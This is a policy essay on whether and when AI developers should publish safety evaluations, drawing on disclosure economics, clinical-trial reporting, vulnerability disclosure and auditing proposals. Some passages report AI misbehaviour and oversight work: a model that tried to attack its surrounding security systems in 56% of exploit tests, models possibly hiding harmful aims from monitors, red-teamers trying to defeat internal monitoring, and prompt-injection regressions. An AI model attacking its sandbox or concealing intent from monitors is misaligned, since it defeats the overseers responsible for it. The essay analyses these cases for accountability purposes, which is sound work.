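The audience's estimates are correct on average, because it allows for hidden results when it judges silence, but they are wrong about individual developers. When p is 0.9, a developer hiding a very poor result of 0.05 gets the same estimate, 0.24, as one that has nothing to report.

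The threshold falls as the audience becomes more certain that results exist. A developer that names every test it has finished by launch raises p to 1 for those tests. It can still postpone the figures, but readers now know that it has them and can draw the unfavourable conclusion, which leaves less room for selective delay. Disclosing the names of outside testers and the dates of their work, as the British lawmakers requested, would have a similar effect.

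A developer that writes its own list of tests can leave out one that went badly. The list is more convincing if the developer publishes it before running the tests, or if external evaluators confirm which tests they carried out.

#### When developers can choose the date

In Dye's model, the developer has only one chance to publish. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a manager who may learn several pieces of information over time and wants a high share price in both of two periods. In the working version (2012), the market is unsure whether the firm has learned something, what it has learned and when.

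"Not Only What but Also When" shows that, in a model of voluntary disclosure, the market interprets later disclosures more favourably than earlier ones, even though the time at which a manager learns something is unrelated to the firm's value. Suspicious readers may therefore not deter delay, since in this model they reward it. The finding doesn't imply that late reports contain worse results, but it does suggest that developers should give the date they finished each test as well as its name, because the model includes uncertainty about when the manager learned something.

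These papers present mathematical models, not findings about AI developers, and their assumptions fit AI evaluations only loosely. Readers don't calculate averages over companies that stay silent, and a developer can publish a true but flattering score obtained through weak elicitation. It may also be unclear which results count as bad news, since a high score for hacking can attract customers and alarm officials. Publishing has drawbacks too, so a developer with excellent results may have an innocent reason to stay silent. The papers are useful for identifying what the economic reply depends on, above all an audience that knows which results exist.

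### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has long dealt with organisations that run tests and then control when the public sees the results. In the United States, the sponsors of many drug and device trials must register each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post summary results there within 12 months of the primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. That date is when the last participant has the final check-up for the trial's main outcome.

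#### How many sponsors meet the deadline

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured how well this requirement works. They repeatedly downloaded the whole registry between March 2018 and September 2019 and wrote software to identify the trials the law covered. They excluded trials when missing data left doubt about whether results were due, so their count of breaches is conservative.

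By 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted them on time for 1,722 (40.9%). Including late submissions, the total was 2,686 (63.8%), and the remaining 1,523 trials had no results in the registry. The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The share of trials that complied had been flat since July 2018.

The law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, to fine sponsors about $10,000 for each day of delay. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no sign that the agency had fined anyone.

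For critics of staged disclosure, this is the best available evidence that a promise to publish later is unreliable, even when the law sets the date. But AI developers differ from most trial sponsors. About half of the trials had sponsors outside industry, and the median trial had 57 participants. Industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with sponsors outside both industry and government, and the sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of the smallest. Frontier AI developers are few, rich and experienced, so they might do better than 40.9%. However, once a trial was overdue, industry sponsors were more likely than others to leave it unreported.

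The study also measured only whether results appeared, not whether the missing ones were worse. The FDA said in 2026 that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results, and its commissioner accused companies of suppressing them. Some evidence of selectivity comes from a different group of studies, those that the FDA requires or sponsors promise when it approves a drug. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) that sponsors published 94.4% of the efficacy results but 75% of the safety results. Sponsors may have had other reasons for the difference, but critics of selective publication would predict this kind of gap.

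#### Newer figures and enforcement

Reporting may have improved since 2019, but the apparent gain of about seven percentage points is uncertain. In its 2026 analysis, the FDA found no results on the registry for 29.6% of the studies that the reporting duty was highly likely to cover. The comparable figure from DeVito and colleagues is the 36.2% of trials with no results posted, not the larger share that missed the deadline. The two analyses may have selected trials differently, and the law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not disclose the period it examined.

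On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, but it has taken formal action much less often. By April, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

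The FDA's few formal notices seem to have had an effect. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes how Ocugen had not posted the results of a trial in which its eye drug missed its main goals. After a warning in 2022, the company submitted them within the 30 days allowed. As of April 2026, the FDA had not collected a fine from any sponsor over missing trial data.

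#### Does medicine support deferral?

Defenders of staged disclosure can also cite clinical trials. Even in medicine, where people take evidence very seriously, sponsors register trials first and the rules give them a year to report results. Few people consider the delay scandalous. An AI developer could likewise announce its tests at launch and publish the results by a fixed date.

The rules for reporting clinical trial results are a good argument that deferral is sometimes acceptable, but they support AI developers less than they first appear to. According to guidance from the National Library of Medicine, sponsors can get more than a year to report results if a product has no approval for any use and they plan to continue developing it and may seek approval. The company may therefore still be unable to sell the product during the delay, whereas an AI developer that publishes its evaluations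 after launch already has users. For drugs already on the market, the law does allow sponsors to wait up to a year after a trial finishes to report its results, while patients keep taking the drugs. But copying that deadline would make little sense for AI, where companies often replace their leading models within months.

Registration also makes delays in reporting medical trial results visible. Anyone can look up which trials exist, what each was meant to measure and when its results are due. DeVito and colleagues used those entries to count the missing results and set up a public website that lists each overdue trial. AI has no comparable register of evaluations, so nobody could do the same count for the tests developers have run on their models.

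## The case for publishing some evaluations later

Developers seldom defend late publication as a general principle, and usually give a reason specific to one model or type of document. Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI summarised the model's hacking abilities in *Path to Astra* (2026) and promised to "share more details" in the system card at launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risk, states that its Risk Reports "will not be published with each new model release". Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that safely releasing abilities as advanced as Gemini 4's required a gradual approach, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur in *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*.

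Together, these statements imply that a model's release date is the right deadline for only some of the evidence, a position many critics of late disclosure could partly accept. It is hard to determine which results each reason for delay covers and when that reason stops applying.

### Analysis takes longer than testing

A developer can finish a test before launch and still not know what the result means. Suppose a model disobeys its instructions in 12 of 1,000 trials. Someone has to read the transcripts, check whether the model recognised the test, rule out scoring errors and decide whether the 12 cases have a common cause. A team that rushes this work may publish a falsely reassuring conclusion.

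Anthropic made a similar argument about its testing schedule in October 2024. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and said the extra days improved its elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", according to its record of changes to the policy. Anthropic was discussing when to test rather than when to publish, but a launch date can put the same pressure on a team.

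The time needed for analysis can justify publishing a document later if it builds an argument from results, as did the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which followed the model's launch within a week. This reason doesn't apply to the scores the company used to decide on the release, because it already had them. It also stops applying once the analysis is finished. Anthropic described the document it published on 10 February as the "external-facing version" of its report, which implies that an internal version also existed. If staff had finished the internal version by launch, the delay was for editing, which a company can plan for in advance.

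Anthropic has also shown that it can publish both documents at once. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and the model's system card are both dated 7 April. Three days later it corrected the update to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Publishing on the same day may have contributed to that mistake, but readers had the argument from the start and could find the error explained in the change log. However, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small number of trusted organisations, so it may have had more freedom over the date than in an ordinary commercial launch.

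### External evaluators work to their own schedules

Outside evaluators often get a model shortly before its release, and they can't finish until they have a version close to the final one. If a developer had to wait for every outside report, a slow evaluator could hold up the launch. The developer might respond by inviting fewer evaluators or giving them easier questions. Letting evaluators report later also protects their independence, since they don't have to agree on the wording of a report by launch day.

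Anthropic's policy is to give outside reviewers each Risk Report within a week of sending it to its board, and to ask them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. A review can therefore appear about five weeks after the board sees the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews completed before the board considers a report, and says it may later require this.

Waiting for reviewers also makes the evidence older. Anthropic (2025) based its pilot report on sabotage risk largely on evidence up to 20 August, when it sent the draft out for review, and then edited the text in response to comments. The report was more carefully checked as a result, but less current by the time readers got it.

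But the late material can be the most important part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have missed this objection.

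The reason therefore justifies delaying the evaluator's findings, but not the developer's own results. At launch, the developer can still name the evaluator, say when it received access and give the expected date of its report. It can also publish provisional findings. The Mythos Preview card included findings from Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Anthropic corrected those findings a day later to match the newest version of Eleos's report.

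Developers also have more control over the delay than the phrase "their own schedules" suggests. If a developer chooses to give an evaluator the model only four days before launch, the evaluator will finish after launch however fast it works.

### A preview gathers evidence

Developers can't get some results until people use a model. Testers can estimate how often a safeguard will block harmless work, but they can't foresee everything customers will ask for. OpenAI expected GPT-6 Astra's protections to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them as people used the model. It had to wait until after launch to measure how often the protections interrupted customers' work.

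Google offered a similar reason for releasing Gemini 4 in steps. It planned to voluntarily give the American government access first, and then collect testers' feedback before opening the model to the public. If a preview is meant to find problems, a report written on its first day will leave out whatever the preview reveals. The report may also describe safeguards that the developer is about to change.

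That is a good argument for a second report, but not for having no report at the start, because the developer must already have tested the model enough to let anyone use it. Those results would also help the preview's users. For example, a tester who knows that a model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in web pages can look for the problem and avoid connecting the model to a company's email.

How much a developer can reasonably postpone depends on who has access to the model. If only invited specialists do, the developer could send them its existing results privately and publish those results after the trial. Once anyone can sign up, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, limited access no longer justifies the delay. The developer can still reasonably wait until general availability to publish evidence gathered during the preview. If it never declares general availability, it needs another publication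 date, or it could postpone the report forever.

### Variants that share a documented model's weights

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use more computation on each question. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the Pro version as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting for "parallel test time compute". Broadly, the system uses the same weights but works on a question several times at once, then selects or combines the results.

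OpenAI has argued that some Pro versions need no separate card. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the card for o3 because both used the same underlying model. For GPT-5, it called the safety results for the ordinary version "strong proxies" for the Pro version and didn't repeat the tests.

#### Why a second card may be unnecessary

The argument is that the Pro version has the same weights as the ordinary model, and therefore the same knowledge, including any dangerous knowledge. Testers should already have tried to find the most the ordinary model can do, including by giving it many attempts at hard problems. An attacker can do the same by asking the ordinary model a question 20 times and then asking it to choose the best answer. If the ordinary model is safe enough to release under those conditions, the Pro version should add little danger.

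If this is right, the results are already public under another name, so the developer isn't deferring them, and a second card would mostly repeat them.

#### How more computation can raise dangerous capability

The argument depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the system can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

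1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

These figures are invented, and real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again. Still, a test that allows one attempt could badly underestimate a system that makes ten. Testers don't always account for this. Anthropic admitted in its October 2024 review that some of its evaluations had lacked "best-of-N", the technique of taking several answers and keeping the best.

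A novice who gets ten different answers to a question about a pathogen may not know which one is correct. A system that is good at selecting the correct answer removes that obstacle, so comparing it to an attacker who repeats the question works better if the attacker is an expert than if they are a novice.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to the missing card for o3-pro. He argued that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters", and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results were unlikely to differ much, it should say so.

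OpenAI accepted part of this objection in the GPT-5 card. It tested the Pro version's biological abilities separately because the ordinary model was close to the company's "High" threshold for biological risk and extra computation can raise scores. This is a sensible limit on the shared-weights argument, which doesn't hold when a modest improvement could take the system over a threshold.

OpenAI doesn't always give readers enough information to apply that limit. When it released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the ordinary reasoning version. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tested the Pro version privately. An outside test of the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro had already suggested that the difference between the Pro and ordinary versions could matter.

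A developer can document a variant without writing another 200 pages. Anthropic covered Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in one card, explaining that they were the same model with different levels of safeguards. A developer could do the same for a Pro version by rerunning the few tests whose results are most likely to change with extra computation and adding the scores to the existing card. OpenAI already documents some small changes promptly. On 7 October, 15 days after adding two models to the Astra card, it published new safety results for updated versions of both in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

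### Models behind the frontier

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was because the model was not at the frontier, according to AllSides (2025), a website that compares news coverage.

The reasoning is that developers have limited time for testing and should spend it on the models most likely to be dangerous. If a stronger model is already available and documented, a weaker one gives an attacker little new. The number of releases also makes a full report for every model look unrealistic. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Many were presumably minor.

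But "frontier" describes a model's overall position, and a model can trail overall while leading in a particular area. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. It reported in its launch announcement that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to those of the older GPT-4o 80% of the time. These results show why customers would adopt GPT-4.1, though not that it was dangerous. Those customers would want to know how reliable its safeguards were.

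Safeguards don't necessarily improve or decline in step with capability. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so it wrote no new Risk Report and skipped some manual tests. It still published a 244-page system card. Reviewing that card in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz noted some backsliding on prompt injections, the hostile instructions that attackers hide in material a model reads. If Anthropic had published nothing because the model was behind the frontier, its customers would not have known about the backsliding.

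Mowshowitz accepted the missing Risk Report as fair, but he warned that a company could misuse the comparison with a stronger model. It might withhold its strongest model because it is dangerous, then relax the checks on a weaker model because the stronger one exists. He didn't think Anthropic had done this. The comparison is more convincing when the stronger model is already available to the people who would use the weaker one.

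A developer that withholds results because its model is behind the frontier is declining to publish them rather than delaying, since the model will be further behind next year. SemiAnalysis found safety results that it could match to a specific model for only 31 of the 857 Chinese releases. Nine of those had results at or before launch and 22 got them afterwards, while 813 releases had no safety disclosure. The firm noted that companies could have run tests privately.

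A short card would meet most of the objection with little effort. It could name the documented model that the developer considers at least as dangerous as the new one, give the scores that support the comparison, and report the safeguard tests that the older document doesn't cover.

### Risk assessed every few months

Anthropic separates its Risk Reports from its model releases because the danger depends on the company's security, its monitoring, the other models it runs and how its staff use its models, as well as on the new model itself. Most of these don't change on launch day. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7, so a full reassessment would have repeated much of the previous one.

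#### How the Risk Reports work

Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model available to the public on its coverage date, which is no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if Anthropic judges that they could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in the previous report.

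For each model, Anthropic must describe the test results and safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also give an overall level of risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report also covers changes in safeguards and decisions to use new models internally since the previous report.

The policy limits how long Anthropic can delay publishing its analysis of some models, though Anthropic decides which models qualify. If it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model, which can appear in the system card. If it judges an internal model to be significantly riskier, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

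Periodic reports can reveal things that system cards would miss. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule that required reports only at release would not have covered it. The report also disclosed that filters against biological weapons had not run on certain contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That failure was in the company's operations and spanned several models. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of periodic reports, changed his mind after reading this one and wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic "did not have to disclose" much of the new information.

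The contractor case also shows a drawback of waiting for the next report. The gap in the filters ended in April, but the public did not learn of it until mid-August.

#### What a reader of the Opus 5.5 card must look up

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, refers to the August Risk Report for its overall alignment assessment. A reader who wants to check that assessment must find that 186-page report and work out how far it applies to a newer model.

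| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date of the August Risk Report |
| 24 July | System card for Claude Opus 5 |
| 14 August | Publication of the Risk Report |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 |

A reader would first need to look up the level of risk and the reason for it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Three weeks earlier, in the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic had supported its case by noting that it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, so a reader who stopped at that card would have missed the change.

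The report also gives the argument behind the new estimate. One of the argument's main claims is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning or visible actions. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one were false. To apply the argument to Opus 5.5, a reader has to check this claim against that model's own test results. The August report can't include them because its coverage date fell well before the model's release.

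Finally, the reader would have to find out who had checked the argument. The policy requires external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions prevent readers from properly judging its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases, but according to Mowshowitz it had not requested one of the August report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomed the transparency of Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

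Periodic assessment is a good reason to keep the company-wide argument in a separate document, but not to move a model's own scores there. The reason weakens whenever a new model or incident undermines an assumption in the latest report. A card that depends on an older report should state the report's conclusion, its coverage date and every assumption the new model might break. That would take a page or two and save most readers from having to search the older report.

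### Details that would help attackers

The strongest precedent for withholding results is coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software security, in which researchers report a flaw privately to the program's maker and publish it after a deadline. The deadline matters as much as the secrecy, because without it the maker would have little reason to hurry, and someone else might find the flaw before it was fixed.

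#### How the deadline works

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program first tells the program's maintainer privately, because the maintainer can fix it. The maintainer usually has 90 days to release a fix. The researcher publishes the details after the fix is released, and normally publishes them anyway if the deadline passes without one.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, helped make the 90-day limit standard. Figures it published in 2022 cover 346 flaws that it reported between 2019 and 2021 and that vendors fixed. Vendors fixed 294 (85%) within 90 days and another 34 during a two-week grace period, and only 18 took longer. The figures exclude a small number of flaws that vendors had not fixed.

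That is a much better record than that of clinical trial sponsors, who reported 40.9% of trials on time. The two groups are too different for a strict comparison, but the difference in their incentives is instructive. The American medicines regulator has to decide to pursue a late sponsor, and it seldom does, whereas Project Zero publishes by default when a software vendor misses its deadline.

In 2021, Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a flaw is fixed on time before releasing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix. In July 2025, it began a trial of announcing a flaw's existence about a week after reporting it to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline, so the public knows that details are being withheld and when to expect them. It includes nothing that would help someone find the flaw.

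#### Flaws found by AI models

AI developers now face the same problem during their tests. Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws that were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in one test, and OpenAI said on 1 September that it was reporting them to the maintainers. Experts testing Astra against a browser and an operating system found more flaws.

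Withholding the technical details was right in both cases. Under the usual limit, the deadline for a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April would have been 6 July, and the deadline for one that OpenAI reported on 1 September would be 30 November. *Path to Astra* gives the number of flaws from one of the tests but no reporting dates or deadlines. If OpenAI followed Project Zero's newer practice, it would publish those dates at launch, so that readers could tell when its reason for secrecy no longer applied. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the withheld text would also let outsiders check later that nobody had changed it.

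Models may make the 90-day limit harder to meet. A model can search for flaws continuously, while many maintainers are volunteers who must check each report and write each fix. If hundreds of reports arrive together, a strict deadline could expose users to flaws that nobody had time to fix. Developers could keep deadlines but agree extensions with individual maintainers and publish the new dates, or help write the fixes.

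#### Results that carry no such hazard

The security argument applies only to details that would let someone exploit a flaw, not to the rest of a system card. OpenAI's announcement of Astra shows that a developer can easily separate the two. OpenAI withheld the details of the model's discoveries but reported that it refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also described a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the simulated tests that told it to develop exploits, and Astra never did. Publishing these percentages gives customers a good deal of information while giving attackers very little.

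Results about a developer's own safeguards are harder to classify. If testers find a prompt that defeats a model's protections, publishing the prompt would help attackers, so the developer can reasonably withhold the prompt until it has fixed the weakness. But the developer both found the flaw and must fix it, and no outsider sets a deadline. The developer should at least publish the safeguards' failure rate at launch, because users are exposed until the flaw is fixed.

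No later fix will make instructions for building a biological weapon safe to publish, so a developer should redact them permanently and say that it has done so. It can still report at launch how well the model performed, how the testers elicited that performance and whether the result crossed the company's threshold.

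## The case for showing full results to regulators and auditors first

A developer that can't safely publish a result can still show it to a few outsiders who agree to keep it secret. People who hold the third position would extend this practice to all the evidence behind a release. Their priority is for a competent outsider to have seen the full results by launch day. They think the public can have a summary then and more later.

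The best argument for this is that an auditor with access to the company's records can tell whether a system card leaves out a test that went badly, while readers of even a 190-page card can't. Such an audit would end the protection that silence gives developers in Dye's model. An auditor can also read trade secrets and hazardous details that no public report would contain. A two-page summary that an auditor has checked might deserve more trust than a long card that nobody outside the company has checked.

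### The auditing proposal

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed version of this idea in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January. They argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the leading developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Their argument is about the limits of public documents rather than when companies should publish them, so a developer could accept all of it and still publish a full card at launch.

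Some of the paper's 48 authors have a stake in its conclusions. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, a founding member of a forum in which evaluation organisations agree common standards. Three authors work at METR, including its president, and two at Apollo Research. Two more work at the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. The paper recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI and insist that frontier companies have explicit insurance for AI risks, so several authors' employers could gain business. No author lists a frontier developer as an affiliation, and the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

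#### What auditors would see

Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models, its computing hardware and how it makes release decisions, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company. For example, a developer might pass an audit of its main product while its staff use a riskier model internally, or relax a filter the week after the auditors leave.

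How much the auditors see and how far anyone can rely on their conclusions depends on the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
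| Moderate | Months | One or more systems in greater depth, safety documents, decision records and staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process they choose | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

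The paper recommends limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes limited assurance as the peak of current practice and the high and very high levels as not yet feasible.

For staged disclosure, the step from limited to moderate assurance matters most. At the limited level, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the moderate level, they rerun a sample of its internal tests and can detect cherry-picked results, so they can vouch for a launch summary much more credibly. But that work takes months, and new models can launch within weeks of each other, so auditors would need to be working inside the company already when a launch approached.

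#### What the public would see

Under the proposal, the full audit report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The company could also publish its own summary if the auditor confirmed that the summary was fair.

These arrangements don't themselves oblige the company to release the rest later, so confidential reporting can replace fuller publication. Anyone who wants the public to have a summary now and more later must add a publication date.

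### Arrangements in law

Under California's SB 53, large developers already send summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services confidentially instead of publishing them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both requirements to address opposition, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed.

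The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It must publish an annual overview of safety incidents, but the committee's analysis mentions no similar overview of the summaries. Officials don't receive the underlying test results, so it is hard for them to find omissions. The EU's Model Report is closer to the third position because it gives the regulator the detailed results.

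Illinois has gone further than California on audits. Its SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, although developers will probably release several generations of models before then. An annual audit also can't replace a check at each launch unless the auditors keep working between their reports.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, under which outside experts would judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. The commentary argued that the act would create a market for independent verification and draw expertise out of the companies that build the models.

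### The voluntary pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Late that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the accord included independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but did not specify how the reviews should work.

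Anthropic has since put part of its pledge into practice. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report with more limited access.

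Developers had tried less permanent arrangements before. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI has also given outsiders access for specific projects. In one, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR published the results in October.

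These examples show that deep access is practical, but the findings can arrive late. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report. METR accepts some staging in its own work. According to The Decoder, it acknowledges that a full investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner.

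Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and they knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. If every developer had to satisfy an auditor before launch, the auditors might delay launches or do the work badly.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In other industries, auditors who depend on their clients for future work have had a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead, and wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate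 audits. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes too large or uncertain to insure.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty would also have difficulty meeting the standard in Anthropic's own proposals for legislation. The Decoder reported that these would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one.

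METR is in a stronger position because it doesn't take payment from developers for these assessments, though it does accept free use of their models. For its investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack, it estimated that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits, as much as Brundage and colleagues think a whole limited-assurance audit might cost. METR also received about $71 million in new funding commitments from other sources in the six months to August.

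An evaluator that takes no money still depends on developers for access. METR acknowledged this pressure in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators knew that their findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but the problem will remain as long as developers can decline to invite an evaluator back. A law that required audits and had someone other than the developer assign the auditor would remove much of the pressure.

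### Whether the auditor can publish without approval

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

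Anthropic now gives evaluators different rights. It can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and the company says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. A launch summary that mentions "independent review" could refer to either arrangement, so it should state whether the developer had to approve what the reviewer published.

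Developers do have a legitimate interest in secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material. Even so, it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

But some protections could undermine the evaluation. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from the developer too, because otherwise outsiders can't fully trust their independence or results. A developer that knows which questions an evaluator is asking can also prepare its models for the test.

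#### The Hugging Face investigation

Some accounts of the Hugging Face investigation say that OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood's investigators, and the investigators' report partly supports this. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack.

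The investigators nevertheless stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI also extended their access from two days to six and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The evidence therefore shows that OpenAI controlled the terms, but not that it suppressed the main findings.

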